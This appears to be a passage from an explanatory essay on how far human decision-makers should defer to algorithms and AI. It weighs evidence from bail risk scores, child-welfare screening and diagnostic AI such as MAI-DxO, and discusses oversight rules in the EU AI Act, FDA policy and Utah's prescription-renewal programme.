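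Much of the algorithm's poor result may come from its cutoff for recommending cash bail rather than from how well the score ranks people. In cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time. When most people behave well, a stricter rule will usually make more errors even if it ranks them correctly. The choice between judge and algorithm depends partly on how bad each type of error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't return.

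The trial involved one judge, and the analysis covered only about 40% of its cases. A second trial has since taken place in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to assess and improve the same instrument, and to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

### Sixty-two judges and the same algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with an algorithm with its cutoff score set to release the same share of defendants. For a judge who released 80%, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimated unseen outcomes by extending the trend across judges, as in the example above.

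Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city between 2016 and 2020. All the judges saw the algorithm's recommendations, and they overruled 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

Overall, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than following the algorithm would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, most of these judges should have deferred more often. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the judges had the score in every case, so the study can't show whether they also did better than they would have without it.

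The better and worse judges had similar amounts of experience, and they overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were too suspicious of people with an out-of-state address and paid too little attention to warnings from court staff, for example about a threat to a victim. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

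The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, the one difference in background that stood out. But this is only a correlation among 62 people, so a court couldn't use it to decide who may overrule the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter, but did not test such training.

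These judges had little of the context that people usually have in mind when they defend human judgment. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants might learn more, but they would also see more irrelevant details, such as a defendant's appearance.

The results from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin judge did better than a recommendation stricter than the judge's own decisions, while most judges in the city did worse than an algorithm exactly as lenient as they were. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

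### What accuracy leaves out

A more accurate decision can still be unfair, and there are several ways to define fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a tool can't normally satisfy all of them when groups have different rates of reoffending. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, but the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who wouldn't reoffend (40%) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). A higher threshold for the first group would reduce its wrongful flags but miss more of its reoffenders. Somebody has to decide which difference between the groups matters more, and better predictions can't settle that. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, because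 arrest records depend partly on where the police look.

Human discretion can reduce or increase racial disparities. Allegheny's screeners kept the gap smaller than the tool alone would have. But in Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap disappeared when teams had the score. That result is tentative because some groups had as few as 23 children.

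People affected by a decision may also want reasons. A lawyer can check the Public Safety Assessment because it adds up points for a few known factors, but staff using the Allegheny and Colorado tools saw a number with no explanation. A judge can explain a decision, but the explanation may not describe how the judge reached it. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they consider many factors.

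A recommendation can make the person in charge less accountable for the result, even though accountability is one reason to keep a person in charge. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation.

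Making judges more accountable may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Finally, a risk score alone cannot determine whether an agency has the legal right or duty to investigate, however accurately it predicts removals. Under Colorado law, the county must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. It should not investigate a family with a long history and a high score if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

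Public acceptance depends on more than the law. Allegheny County's tool had an ethical review before its launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefits in some proposed uses of such tools. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that general distrust of the child-welfare system affects whether families consider its procedures fair. Families that distrust the agency may therefore object to the screener as much as to the score.

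## Whether a clinician should still check the machine

Most of the judges who overruled the bail algorithm would have done better by following it more often. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, JAMA, August 2026) similarly argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its mistakes will probably make care worse.

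### The argument for AI alone

The argument covers the thinking part of medicine, not surgery or other physical work. Emanuel and colleagues name five tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at all five. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

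Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several results in which AI did better than physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time, and human physicians 50% of the time. The one result from real patients comes from a 2023 trial, in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

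Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians may lose skill by relying on it. They cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI that was better than they were did worse than the AI alone. They attribute this mainly to algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly trained experts.

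Medicine has been compared to chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But the comparison favours the machine, because both chess players see the whole board, while a doctor may know a decisive fact that the computer lacks, such as that her patient has stopped taking his tablets. The analogy therefore fits written cases better than work on a ward.

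The article predicts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. It acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. It also cites a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with unusual features, and tests in which language models behaved unpredictably when researchers tried to provoke errors.

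Two of the four authors could profit if the prediction comes true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's main claim plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Such financial interests are a reason to look closely at how the authors chose their evidence, which they did inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 106 experiments behind their claim about teams are older still. This objection doesn't defeat the claim, since the later analysis of generative AI also found that teams did worse than their better member alone.

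### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Two months later, Microsoft published stronger evidence that AI can outperform physicians at diagnosis. Its system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together which questions to ask and which tests to order. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

In the test that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system receives a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, replies using the full case report and invents a realistic result if the report doesn't include the test ordered. A third program rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. This is much closer to a doctor's work than diagnosing a finished case description, although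 some of the test results are fictional.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO solved 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. In a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

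The physicians were generalists who had to work alone, but in a hospital a generalist would normally call a specialist about a case this puzzling. References alone raised their score by 14 points, so help from colleagues might have raised it further. An earlier version of the comparison, which the JAMA article cites, also denied them textbooks and the internet. In that version, MAI-DxO was right about four times as often as the physicians on 56 cases, and its tests cost an average of $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for theirs, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

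These restrictions probably don't explain the whole gap, especially in the emergency cases. But the comparison can't show whether patients would do better, or what would happen if a physician checked the system's answers. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says that Microsoft will next test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers plan to compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The study could show how often each is right when they disagree, which a hospital needs to know before deciding whose answer to follow.

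Another study from the same hospital used real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages, from arrival to admission. The physician Adam Rodman told Narang (2026) that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but this doesn't mean deploying them makes a difference to patients. Emergency doctors often have to decide, before anyone has a diagnosis, who needs treatment first and who can go home.

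### The case for keeping the physician

The professional bodies reject the JAMA argument. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and the American Medical Association (AMA) wants AI to support physicians' judgment. The AMA published a framework in the same week as the article, stating that physicians' tasks will change but their responsibilities will remain. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. These are statements of principle, and the organisations making them represent physicians, who have an interest in the outcome. Individual doctors have made more specific objections.

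One argument for keeping a clinician involved is that somebody has to establish the facts before an AI can reason about them. The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a well-prepared set of facts, but he doubts that patients know which facts matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford experiment in which an AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it read the written case. In a reply in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were describing somebody else's illness. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which a real patient would be less likely to do.

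They are right about that weakness, but the AMIE consultations they offer as counter-evidence used actors with scripts, who can't forget when the pain started as real patients can. A reader commenting on Prasad's essay adds that medical records contain errors too. A wrong diagnosis from ten years ago may reappear in every later note, and an AI working from those notes can't examine the patient to check it.

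Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best example comes from 461 real visits to an online urgent care service. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A physician who could read that recommendation then saw the patient and made the decision. Expert reviewers considered the AI's recommendation optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physician's in 67.1%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the patients mostly had simple respiratory or urinary complaints and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI also gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The results support letting an AI handle simple cases when it is confident, but somebody still has to treat the patients for whom it gives no recommendation.

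A second objection is that a clinician may catch rare failures. Jolene Ackerson, who worked as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive-care unit, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) that more than once the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she felt something was wrong and acted. She believes those patients would have fared worse if she hadn't. Tacit knowledge of this kind is real, and a trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss its value. However, people remember hunches that proved right better than those that didn't. A hospital could test these hunches by having staff record them before the outcome is known.

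The third objection is about responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary by Rodman and Andrew Parsons, who accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that somebody must answer for that choice. A frail patient may refuse an operation that the guidelines recommend so that she can spend her remaining months at home, and there is no correct answer against which to score an AI's choice in such a case.

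This is a good reason to keep a clinician in treatment decisions, but a weaker reason to let her overrule the AI's diagnosis. She can take responsibility for a treatment plan while relying on a laboratory's blood test, and could rely on an AI's diagnosis in the same way. Parsons and Rodman add that responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. If a hospital has her approve 200 AI decisions an hour, she takes the blame without any real control.

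Patients may also simply want a human being. Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doormen with automatic doors discovers that they did more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Prasad suggests that patients could get comfort from a nurse while an AI makes the medical decisions. A health service could also let patients choose, as long as it told them how accurate each option was.

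The final objection is that hardly any of the evidence comes from ordinary care. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the article's claim unproven for this reason. The physician Sumant Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that health services have often improved a measurable step without helping patients. He cites the second Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the notes improved but treatment failures did not detectably fall. Emanuel replies that unresolved rules on liability and payment are holding up trials in ordinary care.

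### Does an average loss condemn every check?

Emanuel explained to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, why he expects checking to do more harm as AI improves. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has very few mistakes to find and a great many correct answers to spoil. Put as a formula, checking raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. The table shows the most she can spoil before checking does harm, if she corrects half of the AI's errors.

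| The AI is wrong in | Correct answers she can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 5 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 case in 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 case in 100 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 1 in 1,998 |

The endoscopists who diagnosed colorectal lesions corrected 42% of the AI's errors and changed 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Their AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so their checking helped. With a better AI, the same rates of correction and error would have made their checking harmful if the AI was wrong in less than about 12% of cases. Emanuel and colleagues are therefore right that a clinician's checking can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves, even if she is as skilled as before.

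But people can change how often they defer to the AI, as Penda's clinicians did after coaching. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the mistakes a doctor catches are 20 times as harmful as those she introduces, she can wrongly change 20 times as many correct answers before patients are worse off. With an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, her limit rises from about one correct answer in 2,000 to one in 100.

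In most past experiments, the person checking the AI saw its answer and could replace it for any reason. A hospital could instead let a clinician overrule the AI only if she names a fact it didn't have, such as a drug the patient has already received. That would preserve broken-leg corrections and prevent many overrides based on distrust alone, though it would also block Ackerson's unexplained hunches. Written cases can't test such a rule properly, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. Participants' inexperience may also have lowered the results. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in a BMJ journal, notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced AI.

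Poor design probably doesn't explain all of the losses, though. Showing explanations or confidence levels has not reliably helped, and doctors using the redesigned GPT-4 workflow still didn't outscore the AI alone. Where an AI has proved more accurate on real patients, a hospital has good reason not to let doctors override it freely by default. It should keep a doctor's check if a trial shows that the check prevents enough serious harm to make up for the correct decisions it reverses.

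### Separate parts of the work

Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, have proposed a third option. They accept that doctors often use AI advice badly, but conclude that doctors and AI should do different parts of the work.

In 2025, Rajpurkar and Topol suggested three ways to split the work between radiologists and AI. The AI could first prepare the patient's history for the radiologist, who then interprets the scan. The radiologist could interpret the scan first and have the AI write up the findings. Or the hospital could divide the cases, so that the AI reports the clearly normal scans and radiologists read the rest.

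All three arrangements remove the step at which a doctor weighs the AI's opinion against her own, which is where the radiologists in the X-ray experiment went wrong. The first two still let errors through, because the second member of the team relies on the first member's work. If the AI leaves a previous cancer out of the history, the radiologist will interpret the scan without knowing about it. She would have to read the original record to notice the omission, and would then save little time.

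Dividing the cases between AI and doctors has better support. In the fact-checking experiment, most of the benefit came from choosing who should judge each statement, and in MASAI most mammograms safely had only one reader. The urgent care AI that gave no recommendation when its confidence was low also fits this arrangement. The main weakness of dividing cases is that an AI can be confident and wrong, and no doctor would see that patient. Doctors would also see only difficult cases, which might tire them and leave trainees without the easy cases they learn from. Few experiments have split the task in advance, so the proposal is promising but has little direct evidence.

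### What the rules ask of the human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. Developers must design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, notice malfunctions, overrule it and stop it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

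Some of this is easy to do. An anaesthetist can switch off an infusion pump if she notices the problem in time. Staying alert to one's own bias is much harder, as the trial of trained doctors in Pakistan showed. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. The patient had antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the AI's advice was ALS, a fatal one, and it cited a muscle test that the doctors had never received. Because doctors can't reliably detect their own bias, hospitals could meet the purpose of Article 14 better by giving overseers specific checks, such as confirming that a test cited by the AI exists.

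A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they can decide without relying primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as devices.

A physician can do such a review when the software cites a guideline and a kidney test, because she can look up both. A language model's written reasons are a poorer basis for review, since they may not reflect how it produced the answer. Reviewing them also takes time, and the radiologists who received GPT-4's explanations didn't seem to check them closely. The exemption depends on a review that clinicians often don't do, even though they could.

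The FDA may be moving towards testing the machine more directly. According to Axios, it published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the possibility of assessing devices with generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Physicians pass examinations and work under supervision before they practise alone. An AI could follow the same path, with supervisors checking many of its decisions at first and fewer once it had a good record.

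In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a programme in which an AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The programme excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI would then handle that class alone.

Doctors can do this job well, because it is limited and they can take their time over each case. Renewals are also safer to automate than new prescriptions, since a doctor has already chosen the drug. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. The AI may also make more mistakes after a software update or when different patients start using it. And if it doesn't ask whether a patient has become pregnant, it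 may renew a drug that could harm the baby. Doctors could catch more of these problems by continuing to review a random sample of renewals and contacting some of the patients directly.
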